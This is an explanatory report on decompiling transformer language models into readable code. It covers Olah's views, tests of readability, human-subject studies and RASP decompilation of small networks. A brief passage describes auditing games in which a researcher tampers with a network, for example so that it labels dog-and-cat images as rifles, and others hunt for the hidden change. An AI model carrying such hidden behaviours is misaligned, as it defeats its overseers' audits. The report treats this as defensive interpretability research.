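# Would people be able to read a program decompiled from a frontier AI model?

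## What decompiling a neural network means, and the claim that people could read the result

To decompile a neural network is to translate it into source code that computes the same thing, exactly or nearly. This report is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A model's behavior depends on its weights (or parameters), which are numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person. Frontier models today have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3, the open model it announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who downloads an open model can print out every weight, but reading the printout doesn't show how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside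 neural networks, would like a program instead. Chris Olah, one of the field's best-known figures, has claimed that people could read that program.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, Lee and Trott (2023) explain how a transformer works using GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), and then revises the vectors in one layer after another (96 layers in GPT-3).

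Every layer begins with attention. The network compares each token's vector with those of the tokens before it, and where two match, it copies information from one to the other. In "John wants his bank to cash the", attention can carry information about John into the vector for "his". The network then passes each vector separately through a hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum to get a single number. The larger that number, the more the neuron changes the token's vector. One neuron in a small model responded to passages about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again.

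GPT-3 has 49,152 hidden neurons in each layer, about 4.7 million in all, and the weights going into and out of them account for 116 billion of its 175 billion weights. Training starts with random weights, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes. The model predicts the next word of a text, an algorithm nudges the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers can record all the weights and activations and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

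Lee and Trott describe how much work one explanation took. A five-person team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team traced the answer to nine attention heads, the units that perform attention within a layer, and took 25 pages to describe and validate them. They did not establish why GPT-2 predicted a person's name rather than some other kind of word.

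### A network rule written as code

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) has an example small enough to write out. Researchers there trained small language models while forcing the vast majority of the weights to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. One task was to end a string in Python code with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. In Python, the part of the network that does this comes to roughly four lines:

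```python
is_quote   = [t in ("'", '"') for t in tokens]
is_double  = [t == '"' for t in tokens]
last       = max(i for i in range(len(tokens)) if is_quote[i])
next_token = '"' if is_double[last] else "'"
```

The first two lines correspond to two numbers that the network computes for each token, one indicating whether it is a quote mark and the other distinguishing single from double. The last two correspond to an attention step that copies forward the type of the previous quote mark, and to the prediction that follows. This small circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted only the circuit's few connections.

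A program is faithful if its behaviour, and ideally its inner steps, match those of the network it came from. Researchers can measure how well the behaviour matches using match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network, but this doesn't show whether the inner steps match. For example, a program that counted the quote marks of each kind and closed whichever kind was left open would give the same answers as these four lines on most ordinary code, but use different steps. If a program needed an extra line to make an exception for the word "o'clock", that line would be a special case, meaning a part of the program that handles a narrow set of inputs and doesn't follow from a more general rule in it.

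In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile to RASP instead of Python. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers rewrite the whole transformer as a RASP program, then intervene on the program's parts to find a small subprogram that is enough to do the task. They often get simple programs this way from small transformers that they trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

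### Weights as a binary without source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover something readable. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argues that researchers studying a trained network are in much the same position, and matches the two cases part by part.

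| Ordinary software | Neural network | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights | Fixed instructions, unreadable as they stand |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture, such as the transformer | Runs the instructions |
| Memory | Activations | Holds intermediate results, which change with the input |
| Variable | Feature | One meaningful item within those results |

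Olah considers the last row, on variables, the most important. A line such as `y = x + 5` means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight determines how strongly one activation affects a later one, so a reader has to know what both activations represent to understand the weight. For this reason, Olah ranks variables above modules, the parts of a program that a person can understand through their inputs and outputs without reading the rest.

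The network's counterpart to a variable is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents with one neuron or a combination of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is now disputed, a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. If that is true, finding features is harder than examining individual neurons. Researchers who accept the hypothesis often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

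The number of possible inputs to a neural network grows exponentially with their size, so nobody can learn what the network does by trying them all. Olah expects code to help because programmers face the same problem with ordinary programs and still manage to understand them. They can do so because the code is a finite description of what happens to every input, and a network's weights are also such a description.

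Olah pointed to a gap in the comparison in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software has source code before it has a binary, but training goes straight from an objective to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone who decompiles a commercial program knows that a readable original existed because people wrote it, but has no such assurance about a network.

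Olah also told the audience that by "code" he meant the weights more than something like Python: "The weights are the code." His example was a car-detecting neuron in a vision model. Its weights connect it to a window detector, with the windows at the top, and to a wheel detector, with the wheels at the bottom. Olah thought no description could be simpler than that. On this reading, the decompiled program is the network itself with a meaningful name on every variable, which is more modest than a program a software engineer might have written and potentially much longer.

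### The claim about the Linux kernel

The claim that people could read the result comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019). Hubinger reported that Olah imagined a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code. The code might be as big as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), but it would be faithful to the model and people could understand it. Hubinger warned that the whole post was his interpretation of what Olah believed, though Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

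The kernel was already a very large program in 2019. According to Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, it passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and 40 million just under ten years later, so in 2019 it had between 20 and 40 million. The latest count is in the title of Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Lines are a loose measure of size because a programmer can put much or little on one. Description length, the number of bits it takes to write an explanation or program down in full, is a stricter measure.

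Hubinger gave the kernel as an example but no calculation. The claim rested on an intuition that networks seem to learn meaningful features and that, with enough effort, people could inspect every neuron. Olah and his colleagues tried hardest to do this with InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 6.8 million weights. K3 has about 400,000 times as many. Hubinger did say that everything depended on how the difficulty grows as models get stronger.

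It was also unclear what "faithful" meant. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked whether it meant identical outputs or only the important elements, and doubted that discrete code could match a network that computes with continuous numbers. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, answered that the program should be able to replace the network with no loss of final accuracy. He would allow rounding the weights and dropping those that don't affect accuracy, but not approximating to make the program more readable. On continuous numbers, he replied that people already understand numerical algorithms. Goh's standard is looser than it sounds, because two programs can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different inputs, a difference that match accuracy would expose.

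In the 2023 talk, Olah said that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it, but that the task could be hard without being impossible. He added that nobody concludes from the difficulty of biology that people can never understand cells. This comparison is about the work of recovering the code, while the 2019 one was about the length of the finished code. Recovering a program may take years even if it is short, and a program that machines extract overnight may be too long for anyone to read.

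### Why anyone wants the code

The main purpose of decompiling a network is to audit it. Hubinger reports Olah's hope that developers could check what a model had learned before releasing it, and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to find the change without looking at the network's errors. Some auditing needs far less than a whole program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that have had further training.

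Olah's larger ambition, which he called wild and far off, does seem to need something close to the whole program. He would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Once made precise, a statement like his is a specification of what a program must or must not do, and others can check the program against it. If a computer can verify each step of a proof that the program meets the specification, the claim is machine-checkable, whether or not a person can follow the proof.

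The other purpose is called microscope AI, a term Nick Cammarata coined. People train a model on data, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. Olah's example was Google Translate. A linguist would read the knowledge of language stored in it instead of asking it for translations. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI that acts. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan proposed the game of go as a test. Players had learned a good deal from watching superhuman go programs play, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about go from the programs' internals.

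### The predicted curve

Whether the code of a frontier model would be readable depends partly on whether stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah expected that they would, up to a point. In Hubinger's account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are hard to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Even larger models become clearer again, and Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier. He expected the trend to last until about human level, after which models would use concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people. In the comments he described these as abstractions that are very useful to anyone who absorbs them but take "more and more effort to understand".

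*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) partly tested the middle of the curve. More than 1,900 people saw images that strongly or weakly activated a given unit of a network, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave over 130,000 answers on nine vision models. With natural images as the examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and no model did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the oldest and smallest of the nine. So the improvement that Olah saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 did not continue in later models. However, the largest of the nine had only 89 million weights, and the experiment tested single units rather than whole computations.

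More recent work better supports Olah's optimism, but not his explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. This suggests that better design made the neurons clearer, whereas Olah had credited capacity. A model with clear neurons can still take a long time to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

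Filan had a more basic objection to the curve. Even if a network uses concepts that people would find easy, inspecting its weights may not reveal them. Human brains contain many concepts that other humans find easy, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the connections between neurons.

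## Setting a test of readability

Whether people could read a decompiled frontier model depends on what counts as reading it, and some definitions are far too easy to meet. For any open model, a perfectly faithful program already exists, namely the software that runs it. The core of that software looks something like this:

```python
weights = load("weights.bin")
x = embed(tokens, weights)
for layer in weights.layers:
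    x = x + attention(x, layer)
    x = x + hidden_layer(x, layer)
next_token = most_likely(x[-1], weights)
```

With every function written out, the program is a few hundred lines long, and a competent programmer could follow all of it. It gives the same answer as the network on every input, using the same internal steps. But for Kimi K3, the first line loads a file of 2.8 trillion numbers. Reading the code would teach someone how transformers work in general, but nothing about what K3 in particular does.

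### Why the length has to include the data

Every network has an explanation of this kind. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a full record of a network's computation on one input the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They count an explanation as faithful only if it matches the network's activations at every layer. The few hundred lines above match them exactly, so a test of readability has to limit length as well as require faithfulness.

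Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the description length of an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and shouldn't depend on the number of possible inputs. This rules out printing the weights, but not much else. Under this limit, the length in bits could equal the square root of the number of weights, which for K3 would be about 1.7 million bits, or a short book. It could also equal the number of weights to the power of 0.9, which for K3 would be about 160 billion bits, or roughly 40,000 novels.

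A programmer can also make code look shorter than it is by moving special cases into a data table. Suppose a decompiled program has a million exceptions like the one for "o'clock", each with its own line. A two-line table lookup could replace all those lines, but the reader would still have a million exceptions to learn. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, distinguishes several kinds of simplicity, including parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation) and conciseness (its description length). The table improves parsimony, because a million exceptions become one entity, but it hardly changes the description length. A fair count of a program's length therefore has to include its data.

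A table of countries and capitals is easy to read because a reader who knows what the columns stand for can look up one row and ignore the rest. But the columns in K3's weights are not labeled.

### What a reader should be able to do

Calling code "readable" can mean different things. The easiest test is whether a person can follow any given line, and the trivial program passes it. Following a whole task from input to output is harder. Redwood Research took 25 pages to explain how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John". Following the entire program is harder still, and takes a team if the program is the size of the Linux kernel. A team can read every line and still miss behaviour that arises when two parts interact, if different people read those parts.

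Researchers who work with small models often use a stricter standard called simulatability. As *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines it, a model is simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. Frontier models have no hope of meeting this. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 5,000 years to get through GPT-3's 175 billion weights once, for a single token. But programmers don't hold ordinary software to this standard either. They expect to be able to do things with the code, and three of these are easy to test:

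- **Prediction:** the reader says what the program will do on a new input.
- **Fault-finding:** someone plants a fault, as in the auditing game that Olah's team played, and the reader looks for it.
- **Modification:** the reader edits the code to change one behaviour, and testers check that this behaviour changed and others did not.

Different purposes call for different abilities, and for reading different amounts of the program.

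| Purpose | What the reader must be able to do | How much of the program people must read |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the model has discovered about the world | Follow a task and state the rule behind it | The parts that deal with that subject |
| Anticipating what the model will do in use | Predict behaviour on new inputs | The parts that affect those inputs |
| Finding a hidden fault before release | Find a planted fault | Anywhere the fault could be |
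| Repairing a fault | Make a change that works as intended | The faulty part and whatever depends on it |
| Promising that the model will never do something | Rule out every route to that behaviour | All of it, including the rarest special cases |

The purpose also determines how faithful the program has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation than someone who wants guarantees. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only ever interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision".

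### Fidelity against length

Dropping a special case makes a program shorter but causes errors on the inputs that case handled. Anyone who decompiles a network has to decide how many such errors to accept. For a language model, match accuracy is the share of tokens on which the program and the network pick the same next token, given the same preceding text. Small differences in match accuracy can make a large difference to the result, as the table below shows for an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. The table assumes that every token is equally likely to be a mismatch, regardless of the others, so the chance of a perfect match is the match accuracy raised to the power of 1,000.

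| Match accuracy | Expected mismatches in 1,000 tokens | Chance of no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Real mismatches aren't independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) takes issue with a similar calculation, which critics have used to argue that language models must fail on long answers. If 1 percent of tokens were wrong, only 37 percent of 100-token answers would be entirely right. The paper's objection is that a few key tokens carry most of an answer's meaning, and that they have their own error rate. If an answer has *n* tokens and *k* of them are key, the chance that it is correct is roughly

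(1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

where *e*<sub>key</sub> and *e*<sub>non</sub> are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest.

The same reasoning applies to mismatches between a program and a network. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 tokens in an answer are key and that match accuracy is 99 percent, which means about ten mismatches per answer. If only 0.1 percent of key tokens are mismatched, all 50 will match in 95 percent of answers. If half of the ten mismatches fall on key tokens, all 50 will match in about 0.5 percent of answers. Two programs with the same match accuracy could differ greatly in how well they substitute for the network.

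*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one with 32 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion, on 7.6 million tokens that the larger model had written. Given the same preceding text, the smaller model picked the same token 89 percent of the time. But on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model got 57 percent right and the smaller one 12 percent. Nearly half of the mismatches changed the meaning, logic or conclusion of a sentence, while the others were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". The mismatch rate ranged from 7 percent in mathematics to 20 percent in question answering. Serious mismatches were more common on rare tokens, which suggests that shortening a program by leaving out its rarest cases could cause serious errors.

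The same family of models gives a rough idea of how fidelity trades off against size. Models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 12, 32, 48 and 57 percent on AIME. The step from 1.5 to 7 billion weights added 20 points, but the step from 14 to 32 billion added only 9. A decompiled program would probably show the same diminishing returns, because the rules that cover the most inputs would go in first. However, these models are networks rather than readable programs, and an exam score isn't match accuracy.

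Programs with match accuracies of 90, 99 and 99.99 percent therefore have different uses. At 90 percent, a threshold used for programs extracted from small transformers, a program may teach a reader a lot about the network but can't replace it. At 99 percent it might replace the network for short answers, and at 99.99 percent for most conversations. None of these accuracies is enough to guarantee that a model will never do something. If a behaviour shows up on one token in 20,000, a program could leave it out and still have a match accuracy above 99.99 percent.

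### Experiments with models that people can see in full

Several teams have already tested how well people can use very small models when they can see the whole model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing the trivial program. They asked 1,000 people to run three kinds of model by hand: decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions; logistic regressions, which are weighted sums; and neural networks with one hidden layer of three neurons. For the regressions and networks, a worksheet took people through every multiplication and addition. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving people space to redo the calculation. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. The results below cover the 930 people who passed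 an attention check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Correct when running the model | Correct after the input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

The 54 percent for neural networks is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People had every weight in front of them and had just done the arithmetic, but they couldn't tell what a small change would do. Some spent more than half an hour on one network. Slack and colleagues suggest people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, but only the networks were that large, so the type of model could also have been the cause.

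*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied length. It used sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. One rule recommended certain foods if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy. The team recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants chose a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the circumstances would affect it.

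In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each extra line added about a second to the time people took. In the experiments on concepts, each newly defined term added about six seconds. Neither length nor new terms significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when asked about the effects of a change than when asked to choose a recommendation.

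People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when they defined it once and referred to it by name. This seems a bad sign for decompiled programs, which would consist largely of newly defined variables, although the experiment used each named concept only twice after defining it. A definition that a program uses a thousand times is much more likely to save readers more effort than it takes to learn.

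### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

The evidence is less encouraging on whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes, as an auditor must. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model added up fixed amounts for an apartment's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted nearly the same price.

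In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see inside the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output followed that model's. The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see inside the model corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national median, had the same result.

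The effect depended on how people used the model. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the gap came back, but a warning that the apartment was unusual removed it. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. Consistent with this, in the first two experiments the people who saw all eight features and their amounts were the worst at predicting the model's output.

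Readable models can still help people find faults. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much the model added for each bathroom. They had time to look for a weakness, while the participants had prices to estimate. An auditor's job is much more like the researchers' than the participants'.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the accuracy of the explanation instead. In the experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The answer depended on whether one stretch of the curve had a peak or a valley, and a highlight showed people where to look. In the four groups, the highlight overlapped with the right stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. After 20 practice rounds, the groups predicted 69, 62.5, 54 and 52.5 percent of the answers correctly, where guessing would get 50. The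 difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but the other two did clearly worse, and no one in them scored above 75 percent. The result suggests that a partly wrong explanation can be almost useless, though an overlap of 70 percent isn't the same as a match accuracy of 70 percent.

Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern. Even with a perfect highlight, only 14 of 51 named the right pattern, and some people who predicted well described a wrong one. Prediction and explanation therefore need separate tests. Asking readers whether the code seems clear can't replace either test, because people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the highlight was perfect.

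### From ten rules to millions of lines

These experiments are more useful for designing a test of a large program than for predicting its result. Most participants were online workers who spent minutes on an unfamiliar task. Programmers can study code for months, search it, run it and ask colleagues or AI systems about it, so the participants' failures don't show that programmers would fail. Their successes don't show that programmers would succeed either, because a reader can look through ten rules one by one, but in a program of millions of lines much of the work is finding the lines that matter. The apartment experiments also used variables that participants already understood, such as bathrooms, whereas somebody still has to name the variables in a decompiled program.

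A fair test of a large program would use pieces chosen at random, because whoever extracted the program will tend to show the clearest ones. Programmers who had no part in the extraction would have a fixed number of hours to predict outputs on inputs the extraction hadn't used, look for planted bugs and make requested changes. A second group would attempt the same tasks with the trivial program, which lets them run the network but doesn't explain it. People can often guess what a language model will write without seeing any code, so only the difference between the groups would show how much the decompiled program helped.

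For some of these tasks, the testers need to know the right answer in advance. *Pando* (2026) did this by training language models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to planted rules. Each rule was a randomly generated decision tree that used up to four of ten named fields, so the researchers could check whether an explanation of the model identified the right fields. The paper doesn't claim that the models store the rules as trees. The rules are also much simpler than most of what a frontier model learns, so readers who recovered them from decompiled code would have passed only the easiest version of the test.

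### Explanatory optimism

Some researchers expect that people would eventually pass harder versions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this view explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise to inputs outside their training data. The strong form of the view covers everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They present the view as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they do argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

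The conjecture allows for networks that use concepts people don't have yet, as long as people could learn them from a good explanation, given enough time and memory aids. It is therefore compatible with Olah's prediction about models beyond human level. The conjecture could fail if a network relies on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms.

As it stands, explanatory optimism is very hard to refute. If readers fail to understand a program, an optimist can reply that a better explanation exists that nobody has found yet. With unlimited time and memory, a person could work through the trivial program by hand, which on a generous reading of "understand" would make the strong form true of every network. The conjecture becomes testable only once someone specifies how accurately the program must match the network, how long it can be, and how many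 hours readers get.

Even under those conditions, a single failure would prove little, because readers would struggle to tell a badly extracted program from one full of alien concepts. Researchers could help to separate the two cases by planting rules in a frontier model. Suppose readers could recover the planted rules, including complicated ones, but did no better than the second group on what the model had learned by itself. The decompiler would then be working, at least on the planted rules, and the obstacle would more likely be the model's own concepts. If this kept happening with different decompilers and well-trained readers, it would be strong evidence against even the weak form of explanatory optimism.

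## What the programs extracted so far look like

The fullest evidence so far comes from Huang and colleagues, who turned whole transformers into RASP code. Their networks had one to four layers, and each had learned a single task. Eleven tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting numbers or copying a string. The other 17 were formal languages, where the network had to predict which symbols could come next under a fixed rule. Other researchers have worked on real language models but have replaced only parts of them.

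### A seven-line program

One of the networks learned to copy a string in which no number appears twice. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it writes 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. This is the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from it, in simpler notation and with descriptive names in place of the original `s1`, `a1` and so on:

```
1. back       = select(pos == my_pos - 1)
2. previous   = aggregate(back, token)
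3. match      = select(previous == my_token, if_marker: previous == START)
4. next_up    = aggregate(match, token)
5. copy_score = project(next_up, same_symbol, if_marker: ignore)
6. base_score = project(fixed_scores)
7. prediction = softmax(copy_score + base_score)
```

Every program starts with two variables. `token` holds the symbol at each position in the string, and `pos` holds the position itself. A `select` line determines which earlier positions to use for each position, and an `aggregate` line copies information from them. Together they do what an attention head does. A `project` line turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols. The prefix `my_` marks a value at the current position, and `if_marker` gives a separate rule for the separator and other markers.

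Suppose the network has already written 14 and 23, so the next number should be 6. For every place in the string, lines 1 and 2 store the number from the place before it in `previous`. At the 6 in the original string, `previous` is therefore 23. The current place holds a 23, so line 3 selects the place where `previous` is also 23, which is that 6. Line 4 copies the 6 into `next_up`, and line 5 gives 6 a high score. Line 6 adds a fixed score for each symbol, which favours the end marker when line 5 hasn't favoured any symbol. Line 7 converts the scores into probabilities.

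The extra clause in line 3 handles the separator, which has no earlier copy to match. It points the separator to the place just after the start marker, where the first number is. A reader can also see that the program would go wrong if 23 appeared twice in the string, because line 3 would match two places to copy from.

### From weights to code

The translation works because a token's vector is a sum. It starts as one part for the token plus one for its position, and every attention head and hidden layer adds another. Huang and colleagues give each part its own variable, so each path through the network becomes a variable in the program. For example, if a head in the first layer copies information and a head in the second layer copies it again, the result gets a different variable from information that only the second head copied.

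One operation gets in the way. Before each attention step and each hidden layer, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector *x* and divides by its standard deviation *σ*. The divisor depends on all the parts at once, so nobody can calculate what one part contributes without knowing the others. Huang and colleagues replace it with a constant:

(*x* − mean) ÷ *σ*(*x*) × *γ* + *β*  becomes  (*x* − mean) × *γ*′ + *β*

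Here *γ* and *β* come from the original training, and the researchers fit *γ*′ to change the network's outputs as little as possible. If a network behaves the same after this swap, the program's outputs exactly match the network's. This assumption is plausible for real language models, since Baroni and colleagues (2025) retrained some to work with a constant divisor and lost little performance.

An exact program can be enormous, though. If *v* variables reach a layer with *H* heads, the attention in that layer takes *H*(*v*² + *v*) lines, because every head compares every variable with every other. The layer then outputs 2(*H* + 1)*v* variables, so with four heads, each extra layer multiplies the number of variables by 10 and the number of lines by about 100.

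Huang and colleagues trained two networks to name the most frequent letter in a string. The exact translation of the first, which had one layer, was 56 lines long. The second had four layers, and its translation was 16,201,616 lines long. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> lines. But after pruning, both of the letter-counting networks came down to the same three (again in simpler notation):

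```
1. shares     = aggregate(everywhere, token)
2. score      = project(shares, same_symbol, if_marker: ignore)
3. prediction = softmax(score)
```

Line 1 weights every position equally, which gives each letter's share of the string. Line 2 uses those shares as scores and ignores the markers, so the most frequent letter gets the highest score.

The pruning tests whether a connection matters causally: the researchers replace whatever it carries with a constant and measure how much the network's output probabilities change. An optimiser does this for all connections together, looking for constants and cuts that leave as few connections as possible while keeping the probabilities nearly the same. It never has to write out the 16 million lines. It first cuts connections between whole heads and hidden layers, then splits what is left into separate paths and cuts again, and finally cuts the individual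 comparisons inside the attention heads.

The remaining program still contains matrices of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each matrix with a primitive, a simple pattern from a library they wrote by hand. In the copying program, the condition in line 1 is a primitive that means "look at the previous place". A second library covers the functions that hidden layers compute, with entries such as "keep the largest value and set the others to zero". They keep a primitive if the program still matches the network well enough with it in place. If no primitive works for a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

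They count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90 percent, and they choose the shortest program that reaches it. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree on every token of the answer. For 50-token answers with independent mismatches, 90 percent match accuracy would require agreement on 99.8 percent of tokens. They apply the threshold before they add the primitives, and two of the 22 programs that the paper prints fell below it afterwards, to 80 and 86 percent.

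### What a single line can hide

The printed programs have between one line and about 20, but some of those lines contain a great deal.

| What the network learned to do | Lines | Match accuracy | What is left besides primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most frequent letter | 3 | 99% | Nothing |
| Copy a string without repeats | 7 | 94% | A list of fixed scores |
| Sort numbers | 5 | 90% | One matrix and one function |
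| Count up from one number to another | 10 | 92% | Four matrices, a list of fixed scores and one function |
| Copy a string in which no pair of neighbours repeats | 9 | 91% | Three matrices |

The matrix in the first line of the sorting program has a row and a column for every number in the network's vocabulary, which makes more than 22,000 entries. A heat map makes it fairly clear that the matrix matches each number with slightly larger ones, so the network can write the next one up. Line 3 is harder to read because it contains a function that no primitive could replace. Huang and colleagues gave the function twelve sample inputs and saw that it picked out the largest entry and suppressed the others. Their description is probably right, but they had to experiment on a piece of neural network still inside the program, because the code alone doesn't show what the function does.

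The last program in the table hides much more in a single matrix. Its fifth line combines the current symbol with the two before it, which gives about 8,000 possible combinations. The sixth line compares every combination with every other, so it needs a matrix of about 64 million entries, while the whole network has fewer than 2 million weights. The matrix finds the earlier place where the same two symbols appeared, so that the program can copy whatever came next. This short description isn't in the program, so the researchers had to work it out from a heat map, and they could print only a corner of the map.

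Across all the programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the hidden-layer functions. People had to interpret the rest by looking at matrices or trying out inputs.

The researchers could not always explain every line. One two-layer network took majority votes on three strings of zeros and ones that were shuffled together, and its program had about 20 lines. Two of these lines largely cancel out, and the researchers could only suggest that another might be a kind of correction. A four-layer network that had learned the same task gave a seven-line program that matched its network better. So the length of the code depends on what a particular network happened to learn as well as on the task. Similarly, the program for brackets nested up to four levels deep had four lines, while the program for up to two levels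 had nine.

More training can also make the code more complicated. Huang and colleagues decompiled the network for copying strings without repeated pairs at an earlier point in its training, when it already did the task almost perfectly. At that point, it compared the two symbols separately and added the results. It later switched to a method that uses a table of 8,000 combinations, without getting noticeably better at the task.

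### Which networks decompile

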